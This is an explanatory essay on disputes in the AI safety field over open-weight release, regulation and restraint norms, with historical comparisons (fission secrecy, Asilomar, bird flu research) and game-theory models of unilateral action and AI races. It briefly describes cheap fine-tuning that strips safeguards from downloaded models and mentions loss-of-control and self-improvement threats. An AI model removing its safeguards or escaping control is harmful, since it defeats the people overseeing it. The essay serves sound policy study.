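# Divisions within the AI safety community over release and regulation strategy

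## Who disagrees, and over what

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, company staff, advocates and funders who work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as AI-assisted pandemics or systems that escape human control. Its members agree that the danger is real but disagree over who should be able to download a powerful model, what the law should require of the companies that build one, and whether development should slow or stop. The disagreement became public in 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of a language model called GPT-2. By November 2026, a bill to ban one class of AI outright was before the US Congress.

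Part of the disagreement is about facts. More than 100 experts guided the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and they differed over how fast AI will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards will be adequate. They agreed that capabilities were improving faster than many experts had anticipated and that current ways of managing the risk are insufficient. But people who share a forecast also disagree over strategy. For example, two researchers can both expect AI to make cyberattacks easier, but one will want to withhold the model while the other wants every defender to have a copy.

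### The groups

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They mostly sell access to closed models, which means that customers send requests and get answers while the company keeps the weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and change the model.

Open-weight developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Meta and the French company Mistral have done so, but Hedlin noted in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) that most of the capable open-weight models now come from China, naming the GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Hedlin also cited a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities.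 If that is right, a closed lab that withholds a model because it is too good at hacking delays public access to that capability by about half a year.

Safety researchers work at universities, non-profits, government institutes and the frontier labs. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces them to two networks. One grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong, and the other around Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, which has put more than $530 million into the field since 2016. (Justen works for a journalism centre that Coefficient Giving funds.) The networks disagree strongly about Anthropic, which seven senior OpenAI staff founded in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously enough. Many people close to Yudkowsky see Anthropic as another company building dangerous AI, and a hypocritical one. People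 closer to Open Philanthropy tend to answer that only a lab at the frontier can do the necessary research, set a standard that its rivals feel pressure to match, and warn governments when something goes wrong.

*AI discourse analyzed* found the same split when it grouped about 740 Twitter accounts by the views in some 400,000 posts. People worried about AI fell into two clusters: one was confident that good institutions and technical safeguards can make advanced AI safe, and the other tended to expect catastrophe. Advocates of open source had their own cluster. The clustering was based on summaries written by an AI model, so the boundaries are rough.

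AI ethics researchers study harms that AI already does, such as biased decisions, abuse of the workers who prepare training data, and the concentration of power in a few companies. Timnit Gebru, whom Google fired in 2020, is a leading figure. According to Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, ethics researchers argue that a fixation on speculative extinction draws money and talent away from people whom AI is hurting now, while engineers complain that calls for justice or inclusivity are hard to turn into anything they can build. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conference venues and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. This figure probably overstates the divide, since 51% of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields.

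The fields mostly ignore each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to sort 3,555 papers by how they treat the other field, and it classified 95.4% as disengaged. Only 32 papers tried to discredit the other field, and 59 tried to join the two. Papers that never mention the other field count as disengaged, so the 95.4% reflects silence far more than hostility.

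People and companies often cross these lines. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced two founders of DeepMind to the investor who gave them their first major funding. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025. OpenAI sells closed models but also published an open-weight one, gpt-oss, in 2025. When the chipmaker Nvidia organised a letter defending open weights in July 2026, OpenAI and Google signed a few days late and Anthropic did not sign (Masnick, 2026).

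Different uses of the word "safety" add to the confusion. *The AI Factions*, Gage's guide to US AI politics, lists four meanings: extinction risk for the safety community, discrimination for ethics researchers, child protection for President Trump's populist base, and, for the pro-industry right, a disguise for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the firms they should restrain.

### Ways to release a model

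"Open" and "closed" are the two ends of a range. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes the steps between them and how a more open release lets outsiders audit and study more but gives the developer less control. The main options are listed below in rough order of openness.

| Option | What outsiders gain | What the developer can no longer undo |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing directly; they may not know that the model exists | Almost nothing |
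| Selected partners | A few organisations can test the model or prepare defences | What the partners have learned; the developer can still end their access |
| Paid access | Any customer can use the model and probe it from outside | Answers already given, including any that a rival uses for distillation (training another model on them) |
| Staged release | Smaller versions or early access first, and time to look for harm | Every stage already published |
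| Open weights | Anyone can run, study and modify the model without permission | All of it: copies circulate for good |
| Full open source | Training data and code as well, so that others can retrace how the developer made the model | The copies, and the method too |

Staged release fits the order awkwardly because it is a schedule, which a developer can stop early or continue until the weights are published. Solaiman puts it nearer the closed end.

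The main disagreement is over releasing model weights. A company that runs its own model can monitor users, slow them down or cut them off, but it loses these controls once people download the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models "come with no undo button". Users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards at little cost by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel point to thousands of such altered models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Licence terms do not help much. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military users allegedly used its models anyway.

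Restrictions on access to a model's weights can fail quickly. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. Solaiman considers limiting downloads to approved users unreliable because researchers share files with one another, though she still thinks the barrier is worth having.

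Closed release also has drawbacks. Only the developer can study a fully closed model, the public sees only the demonstrations the company picks, and a handful of rich firms decide what everybody else may use. Open weights let start-ups, teachers and governments use tools they could not otherwise get, and let independent researchers check a company's claims. Releases commonly called "open-source AI" usually include only the weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) reserves "fully open" for releases that also include the source code and training data, such as the 2022 release of BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 researchers built in public.

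One serious worry does not fit on this scale. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026), who works for a company that serves open-weight models, worries most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. A lab could start this process with a model that no one outside it has ever used.

### What the law might require

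The most permissive position is to pass no new law, leaving companies bound only by existing statutes and their own voluntary commitments. According to Justen, this position is defended by accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. They argue that regulation could give governments Orwellian powers, that established firms could use talk of safety to shut out small companies and open-source projects, and that every year of delay means losing the lives better AI would have saved and the discoveries it would have produced.

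Transparency duties go one step further by requiring a developer to publish its safety plan, for example, or report serious incidents. Officials learn more but gain no power to stop anything. Mandatory testing requires the developer to check a model for particular dangers before release, perhaps with outside examiners. This requirement is only as useful as the tests themselves, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes methods for measuring the capabilities and risks of general-purpose models as still "nascent".

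Under licensing, a company must get a regulator's permission to train or release a model above some level of capability, and the regulator can refuse. Critics see a greater risk of regulatory capture here than with any other option on the scale, because a large firm can afford the lawyers and a small one may not. Supporters reply that drug companies aren't allowed to approve their own drugs. Petropoulos and colleagues want conditions that tighten as models grow more capable, perhaps with some weights released only to verified users. They expect such a system to begin with voluntary efforts and later become law.

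Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances, without necessarily stopping it. A ban forbids a class of system, either temporarily or permanently. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that danielms supports, would prohibit AI far beyond human ability and pause advanced development in the meantime. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a poll in which AI experts were split even on a narrow ban, which would cover future open-source models that could help create weapons of mass destruction.

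A person's view on release does not determine their view on regulation. danielms, for example, wants frontier development stopped by law and open-weight models left alone. A lab can keep its weights private and still lobby against licensing.

### How a norm holds without legal force

Few of these rules have been law for most of the period since 2019, so much has depended on norms. A norm is a rule that a group expects its members to follow even though no law requires it. In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), people follow a norm because they prefer to conform if they believe both that others will and that others think everyone should. A lab that delays a product for safety tests will lose customers if its competitors do not delay theirs, so its willingness to wait depends on what it expects them to do.

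People can badly misjudge what others are willing to do. In a 1972 study, every landlord interviewed said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. Labs could similarly underestimate each other's readiness to hold back, and public quarrelling would make this more likely.

Reputation helps enforce the rule. Sanctions for breaking a norm can be material, like a fine, or symbolic, like open disapproval, according to the encyclopedia article *Norms*. For an AI company, disapproval matters most when it comes from researchers it hopes to hire. Reciprocity also helps enforce the rule, because parties who deal with each other repeatedly can return restraint for restraint and answer a breach in kind. One hypothesis is that cooperative norms emerge in close-knit groups for this reason. A few labs whose staff know one another fit that description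 better than a field spread over several countries, some of them rivals. Norms can also collapse abruptly, and nobody can simply amend one as a legislature amends a statute.

### Four ways a split might weaken one

The simplest way for a norm to fail is defection, when someone ignores it. Many norms survive occasional violations, but a norm against publishing dangerous model weights may not, because a single release gives everyone the model. The most optimistic member of the group therefore decides for everyone, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

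Competing standards do damage even when every company follows its own. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for when a developer may release an advanced model's weights, so one firm can release, after minimal evaluation, a model that another would judge too dangerous. They also noted that Meta had released the weights of its most advanced models without any public assessment against its own safety framework. Without an agreed standard, outsiders have little basis for holding such a company accountable.

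Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* complains of a "cacophony" of contradictory views and policy demands from people who all say that AI is risky. A legislator who hears one expert call for licensing and another call it a gift to big companies has a defensible reason to do nothing. The experts lose credibility this way even without an open fight. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that when the sides don't talk to each other, caricatures of each go uncorrected, which also makes it harder to agree on priorities.

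Developers can also justify a release by pointing to what their rivals have already released. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the model for malicious tasks under controlled conditions, concluded that it was no more dangerous than models already available, and released it. This argument relies on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible. Petropoulos and colleagues report that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one, each developer can reason soundly about its own release and the field can still reach an outcome that none of them would have chosen at the start.

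A norm can fail for reasons unrelated to divisions in the safety community. Roytburg and Miller observe that profit depends more directly on capability than on restraint. Even a united community might have lost many of the same contests to commercial interests or competition between states. Blaming a failure on division requires some reason to think the norm would have survived with everyone's support.

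### The case for dissent

Unity behind a bad rule has no value, so someone has to object. Many norms are harmful or too rigid to fit new cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Bicchieri's finding that inefficiency alone does not end them. Corruption, for example, persists in societies that it is ruining. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh write that confrontation, at its best, exposes assumptions about whose evidence counts and who gets to define "real" safety work, but that its radical forms often turn into personal attacks.

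Dissent can also separate bundled demands. danielms accepts the most alarming forecast but denies that it requires a ban on open weights, arguing that current open-weight models are neither intelligent enough nor able to run long enough to improve themselves. Advocates who want both measures now have to defend each separately. Objections can also delay premature rules. A capability threshold that a legislature sets today, using immature tests, may fit next year's models badly and be slow to repeal. In *the flood*, Leicht worries about the reverse case, in which a politician who cares about frontier safety but departs from the orthodoxy on privacy or copyright concludes from recent fights that new ideas are not worth the trouble.

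Solaiman counters that waiting for long-term evidence is infeasible with high-risk systems, and Özcan and colleagues warn against treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as proof of safety. How much patience dissent deserves depends partly on what happens if the dissenter is wrong. A legislature that delays a licensing law because of a mistaken critic can still pass it a year later, but a developer who publishes a model's weights in the mistaken belief that the model is harmless cannot undo the release.

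## Splits among scientists before AI, 1939 to 2014

### Fission, 1939 to 1940

In early 1939, nuclear physicists faced an irreversible decision about publication. German chemists had just reported that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each split released two or more neutrons, those could split more nuclei, starting a chain reaction that might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists to keep the number of neutrons released out of the journals so that Nazi Germany could not use it.

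Szilard had proposed something similar in 1935, before anyone knew of fission. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a history based on the participants' papers, he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that dangerous results should circulate only among nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also disliked secrecy on principle and suspected that he had patented the idea to make money.

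In 1939 Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's request with "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that Fermi considered a chain reaction a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it. Szilard thought he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unproven possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

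In March two teams at Columbia, one of them Szilard's, found that fission does release neutrons. They sent papers to the *Physical Review* but asked it to delay printing them. Fermi wanted to publish but agreed to go along with the majority. When they learned that Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had reported the same finding in *Nature*, Fermi thought there was nothing left to keep secret. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, on which a chain reaction depended.

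On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists submit papers as usual, to establish who had been first, but that journals hold them while laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark exchanged manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr went along, though he doubted both that fission could cause a devastating explosion and that physicists could keep important results from military experts. A Washington group that had also detected neutrons agreed to withhold future papers, which left the French as the main group yet to agree.

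In Weart's reconstruction, Joliot's group refused for several reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of science. The group expected nuclear power long before any bomb, and thought it might not get money for that work unless it published first. Its members also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringe of Columbia. Fermi had written to Joliot in February, two days after Szilard's first letter, without mentioning secrecy. A press release then wrongly credited the Washington group with already announcing the French discovery. Joliot's team replied that the proposal was "very reasonable" but came too late. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of 1945, instead blames a letter that reached the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined.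 In both accounts, the French refused partly because they thought Americans were already publishing.

On 22 April, Joliot published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. (The true figure is about 2.5.) The estimate prompted a British physicist to warn his government and German scientists to write to theirs, and it may have encouraged the Soviet programme too. George Pegram, who headed Columbia's physics department, also gave up on secrecy and decided to publish, partly because Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois knew the results, which seemed to show that the secret was out. In fact, Szilard had told the Illinois physicist and sworn him to secrecy.

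One group's dissent broke this agreement, an early case of the unilateralist's curse. But the agreement could not have kept the basic idea secret for long. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each independently thought of a fission chain reaction within about a week.

### Why the second attempt worked

After war broke out in September 1939, French, German and British scientists stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing almost as before. Szilard withheld one of his papers in February 1940 and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis. When Fermi's group found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, making it suitable for a reactor, Szilard asked Fermi to keep the result private. Fermi lost his temper, but this time Pegram sided with Szilard. The government's uranium committee offered little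 help. At its April meeting, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

Then in June two Berkeley physicists published a discovery that helped show how to make plutonium, without noticing its connection to weapons, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, had become chairman of a National Research Council subcommittee on uranium publications. (Weart dates his proposal to about the start of June, Smyth to April.) Breit asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His subcommittee circulated these by mail, cleared the harmless ones and held back the rest. Within a few weeks it controlled all American publication on fission. No law required anyone to take part, and the system was still nominally running in June 1945.

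The war explains much of why Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit as France was falling that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure. But Breit's plan was also better designed. Szilard had needed a promise from every laboratory in four countries, whereas Breit needed only the editors of American journals, because the Europeans who might have published first had already stopped publishing. Breit wrote as an officer of the National Academy's research council, so no French or American physicist could mistake his effort for a personal venture. He also promised authors that their papers would eventually appear with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Szilard had also come to see the need to compensate authors, and had suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications.

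Historians disagree about how much the secrecy achieved. Weart thinks the carbon figure might have changed the course of the war, since German scientists measured carbon wrongly, abandoned it and turned to heavy hydrogen, which they never had enough of. Ord is less sure, because Soviet physicists published accurate figures in a prominent journal and the Germans apparently did not notice. Katja Grace wrote a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. According to the summary in MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

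The historian Alex Wellerstein gives more weight to the institutions that followed. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, he says that even the failed campaign of 1939 got physicists thinking about security and led to their first serious system of publication review, which later became part of the Manhattan Project's secrecy. Physics Today's *the conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, also describes formal controls rapidly replacing self-censorship. The scientists who built the system expected it to be temporary, but much of the secrecy became permanent. Fermi and Bohr had more reason to fear this outcome than Szilard's allies acknowledged.

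### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the 1970s, biologists tried a different kind of restraint by postponing the experiments themselves. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had planned to use a tumour virus in recombinant DNA work, which joins genetic material from different species. A colleague worried that the combined DNA might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg stopped because he could not be certain that his staff were safe. According to TIME's *DOOMSDAY*, he was then "really shocked" to learn that other scientists were requesting materials for the same sort of experiment.

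In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They urged caution in work with other animal DNA but did not ask scientists to defer it. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write guidelines and called for an international meeting early the next year. The 11 signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay would hold back some worthwhile research.

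Many scientists protested. Yet everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the moratorium on some recombinant DNA research, with lawyers to advise them and 16 journalists watching. Donald Fredrickson, who became NIH director that year, later remembered the event as "both exciting and confusing" in his *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Most participants wanted to resume the research under strict rules. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) identifies two opponents of the final statement, the Nobel laureates James Watson and Joshua Lederberg. They argued that regulating risks nobody could quantify might bring police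 into the laboratory. Seven months earlier, Watson had signed Berg's letter calling for the moratorium.

Objections also came from outside the conference. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought NIH had an irreconcilable conflict of interest because it would regulate research it funded, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Fredrickson estimated that he spent a third to a half of his working hours from 1976 to 1978 mediating the controversy.

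NIH's 1976 guidelines matched precautions to the type of experiment. Four levels of physical containment ran from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and showers on exit. Three levels of biological containment limited what would happen if bacteria escaped. At the middle level, researchers had to use a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. NIH could amend the rules, and within a few years most researchers had concluded from experience that the dangers were minimal.

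The field could keep the pause despite its divisions because the pause required little of the people who disagreed with it. It covered two types of experiment, and they could argue for ending it at a meeting a few months away. Waiting would take some time, but breaking the pause could damage a scientist's reputation and perhaps jeopardise a grant, since NIH paid for the vast majority of the work. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the technique and stood to gain from continuing, had signed the letter. Money from outside science was not yet an incentive to continue either. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the organisers' summary, noted that the techniques had no practical application so far.

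Both camps can cite the outcome as support for their position. Watson and Lederberg were right that the field was regulating dangers it could not measure, and those dangers turned out to be small. Berg later argued that caution had slowed the work only briefly, and that common rules had reassured the public and helped the research move forward. None of the bills in Congress to regulate the research became law.

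### Bird flu research, 2011 to 2014

By 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from one person to another. That year two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. The work might help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in the wild, but an accident, or someone repeating the work to cause harm, could start a pandemic.

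In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the flu papers' conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work, though it could not compel them to do so. The journals would consider redaction if the government found a way to give the full papers to researchers who needed them, but export controls and freedom-of-information law made that difficult. Many flu scientists objected that health laboratories needed the details, and that colleagues and reviewers already knew much of what the board wanted to hide. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, mostly flu specialists, favoured eventually publishing the papers in full.

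The board reversed itself in March after seeing revised manuscripts and hearing new evidence about the risks and benefits. It backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June. Board member Michael Osterholm complained that the meeting had favoured the case for publication. Redaction would have been hard to carry out even if the board had stayed united, because no working system existed for sharing the redacted material.

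The researchers' own pause was more successful. In January 2012, 39 flu scientists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days while governments and the public discussed them. They later extended the pause, then ended it in January 2013 except where national rules or funders still prevented the work. Unlike Berg's group, they stopped after obtaining the disputed results, and they presented the pause mainly as time to explain the benefits and safety of work they intended to resume.

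The argument returned in the summer of 2014, after US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu and found forgotten vials of smallpox. In July a group of scientists and public health experts, the Cambridge Working Group, called for researchers to curtail the creation of new potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. It proposed a modern version of the Asilomar process. A rival group, Scientists for Science, answered later that month that researchers could do the work safely under existing rules, and that the best defence was to run high-security laboratories well rather than limit the kinds of experiment. It also doubted that anyone could calculate the benefits in advance, because discoveries are unpredictable and accumulate slowly.

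The two groups disagreed about who should bear the burden of proof. If nobody could estimate the risks and benefits, the Cambridge group's rule would stop the work and its opponents' rule would let it continue. In October 2014, the White House paused new federal funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous and ordered a review, citing the recent laboratory accidents as a reason. This was close to what the Cambridge group had wanted, but the accidents probably did more than the petition to bring it about. The government lifted the pause in December 2017.

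### Which rules held

| Proposed rule | Whose cooperation it needed | Who could enforce it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold fission results, 1939 | Every leading laboratory in four countries | Nobody | Failed within weeks |
| Review fission papers, 1940 | American physicists and journal editors | The editors | Lasted through the war |
| Defer DNA experiments, 1974 | Every laboratory with the technique | NIH, by withholding grants | Held until Asilomar |
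| Redact the flu papers, 2011 | Two teams and two journals | The journals | Reversed in about three months |
| Pause flu experiments, 2012 | The few groups doing the work | The researchers and their funders | Held for a year |

Having few actors helped but did not guarantee success. The 1939 plan failed because one of a handful of laboratories refused to join, while the DNA pause covered many more laboratories and held. Nearly everyone covered by the DNA pause depended on the same funder, and Breit's committee had the cooperation of the journals in which physicists made their names. The redaction plan also had willing journals, but it required them to hide results that already existed. Both voluntary pauses on experiments held, perhaps because an experiment that nobody has run has no results to leak. They were also short, and people who disliked them could see when they would end.

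Like these scientists, AI developers are few and know one another, but they depend on different institutions. A biologist in 1974 needed NIH funding, whereas a frontier lab raises money from investors and customers, who may reward it for moving first. Commercial interests entered the DNA case late. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, after Asilomar. Journals have even less influence over AI developers. A company can post model weights online without an editor's approval, and OpenAI both developed and published GPT-2.

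Secrecy also works differently in AI than it did in nuclear physics. Physicists published by default, so withholding a paper was a sacrifice and showed restraint. A company that keeps its weights private also protects its product, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it is acting from restraint or commercial interest. Building a bomb from published fission research took far more work than running a released model does. Ord puts peak employment on the Manhattan Project at a little over 125,000 people, while a downloaded model needs only computers to run.

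Even very tight security may not keep ideas secret for long. Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British bomb programmes to the Soviet Union between two months and two years after each breakthrough, and doubts that companies in peacetime would do better. He also warns against relying on the bomb as a guide to AI, since the world is not on the brink of total war and companies may take the place of national programmes. The war gave American physicists in 1940 a common enemy and a reason to keep quiet, whereas rivalry with China gives AI companies a reason to go faster, and they can't settle that rivalry among themselves. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that individual scientists organised Asilomar, while nation states made the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month later.

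During the flu pause of 2014, the White House could withhold federal money, but it could only ask privately funded researchers to stop. Frontier AI labs also get most of their money from private sources.

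## How one dissenter can undo shared restraint

Between 2013 and 2019, before most of the disputes over AI, a few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at OpenAI tried to work out when shared restraint fails. They studied two causes. Well-meaning people can disagree about whether an action is harmful, which better discussion may resolve. They can also agree that it is harmful but go ahead because they would lose too much by holding back alone, and discussion does little to change that incentive.

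### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take an action alone. Each member estimates the action's value, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. A harmful action therefore happens whenever one member overestimates its value enough, so the group acts too often even though nobody in it is selfish or biased.

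Suppose five labs could each release the same harmful model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. All five hold back with probability 0.9^5, or 59%, so there is about a 41% chance that at least one releases it. If release required at least three labs to judge the model safe, the chance would be about 0.9%.

This calculation depends heavily on the labs making their mistakes independently. They may rely on the same safety tests, and a flaw in one test could mislead them all. Correlated judgments make unilateral action less dangerous, but they also make voting less useful. If the five labs always reached the same verdict, the chance of release would be 10% under either rule. If they shared a verdict half the time and judged independently otherwise, it would be about 25% when any lab may act alone and 5% under majority rule.

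In the general version, each of N agents sees the action's true value V plus a random error. The chance that at least one wrongly acts is 1 − F(−V)^N, where F(−V) is the chance that an agent's error is too small to make the harmful action look good. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, a single agent acts wrongly 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50% with four agents and 97% with twenty.

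Requiring everyone to consent creates the opposite problem. If a release would do good but each of five labs has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, a unanimity rule blocks it 41% of the time. Bostrom and his co-authors compare this to vetoes in the UN Security Council, some of which may reflect honest misjudgments of the common good. A majority rule reduces the risk of both blocking good releases and allowing harmful ones.

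### Deferring to the group

Their remedy, a "principle of conformity", is for people in this position to become less willing to act alone (or to veto alone), by enough to cancel the bias. People who disagree can start by sharing evidence and reasoning, but that may not produce agreement. When the dispute is about publishing dangerous information, sharing the evidence may itself do the harm.

An agent can also correct for the curse on its own. Its decision to act matters only if nobody else would act, so it should judge the action's value assuming that its own estimate is the highest in the group. In one version of the model, a lone agent would act on any estimate above zero, but two agents should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four only if it is above 1.

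People who can't agree can keep their own opinions and still defer on whether to act. They can follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think a majority would approve. Even letting the tallest member decide would remove the bias, because height has nothing to do with optimism.

Deciding who gets a vote is harder. A vote among the labs able to release a model leaves out any lab that thought the technology too dangerous to build, which tilts the result towards release. It also leaves out the public. National laws may only move the problem from labs to countries, since the most permissive country then decides for the rest.

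The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* argues that people wrongly treat the curse as a flaw in all collective action, because agents who allow for their own fallibility can largely escape it. This holds within the model, but such agents need a fair idea of how many others could act and how reliable everyone's judgment is. Another reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, complains that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else.

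There are awkward historical cases too. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed the hopelessness of the American position in Vietnam, although most colleagues with access presumably opposed the leak. In an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) add Galileo as another example and concede that the principle could help already powerful groups, such as a criminal cartel, hold together. They suggest counting outsiders among the voters, which might have justified Ellsberg's leak. They also argue that people in the past were often too deferential, so a bias towards acting alone may have done some good by accident. This defence of acting alone is weakest where nobody can reverse a mistake, as with published model weights.

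### Racing with fewer precautions

The curse assumes that everyone acts for the common good. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models teams that can care who wins. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

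A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe success no better than a disaster.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each win taken from a rival is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds ε of disaster risk in the 1/n of races that the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean fewer precautions. A larger μ makes the race safer because skill counts for more relative to corner-cutting.

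Using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ = 2, the chance of disaster is as follows.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because each has to choose one level of safety for both close and lopsided races. Once teams know their own capability, the weak ones cut precautions to catch up. When everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its safety at its lead divided by e, the level at which the runner-up no longer gains by cutting further. A leader that is barely ahead therefore takes almost no precautions. Large leads in other races can't raise average safety enough to make up for this, because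 safety can't go above 1.

Adding teams to a race usually makes it more dangerous. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that developers who fall behind cut corners. In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company that develops safely moves one step a round and pays a cost, while one that develops unsafely moves 1.5 steps and raises its own risk of a setback. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players in a similar race took more risks once they were behind. That finding came from exploratory analysis. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone.

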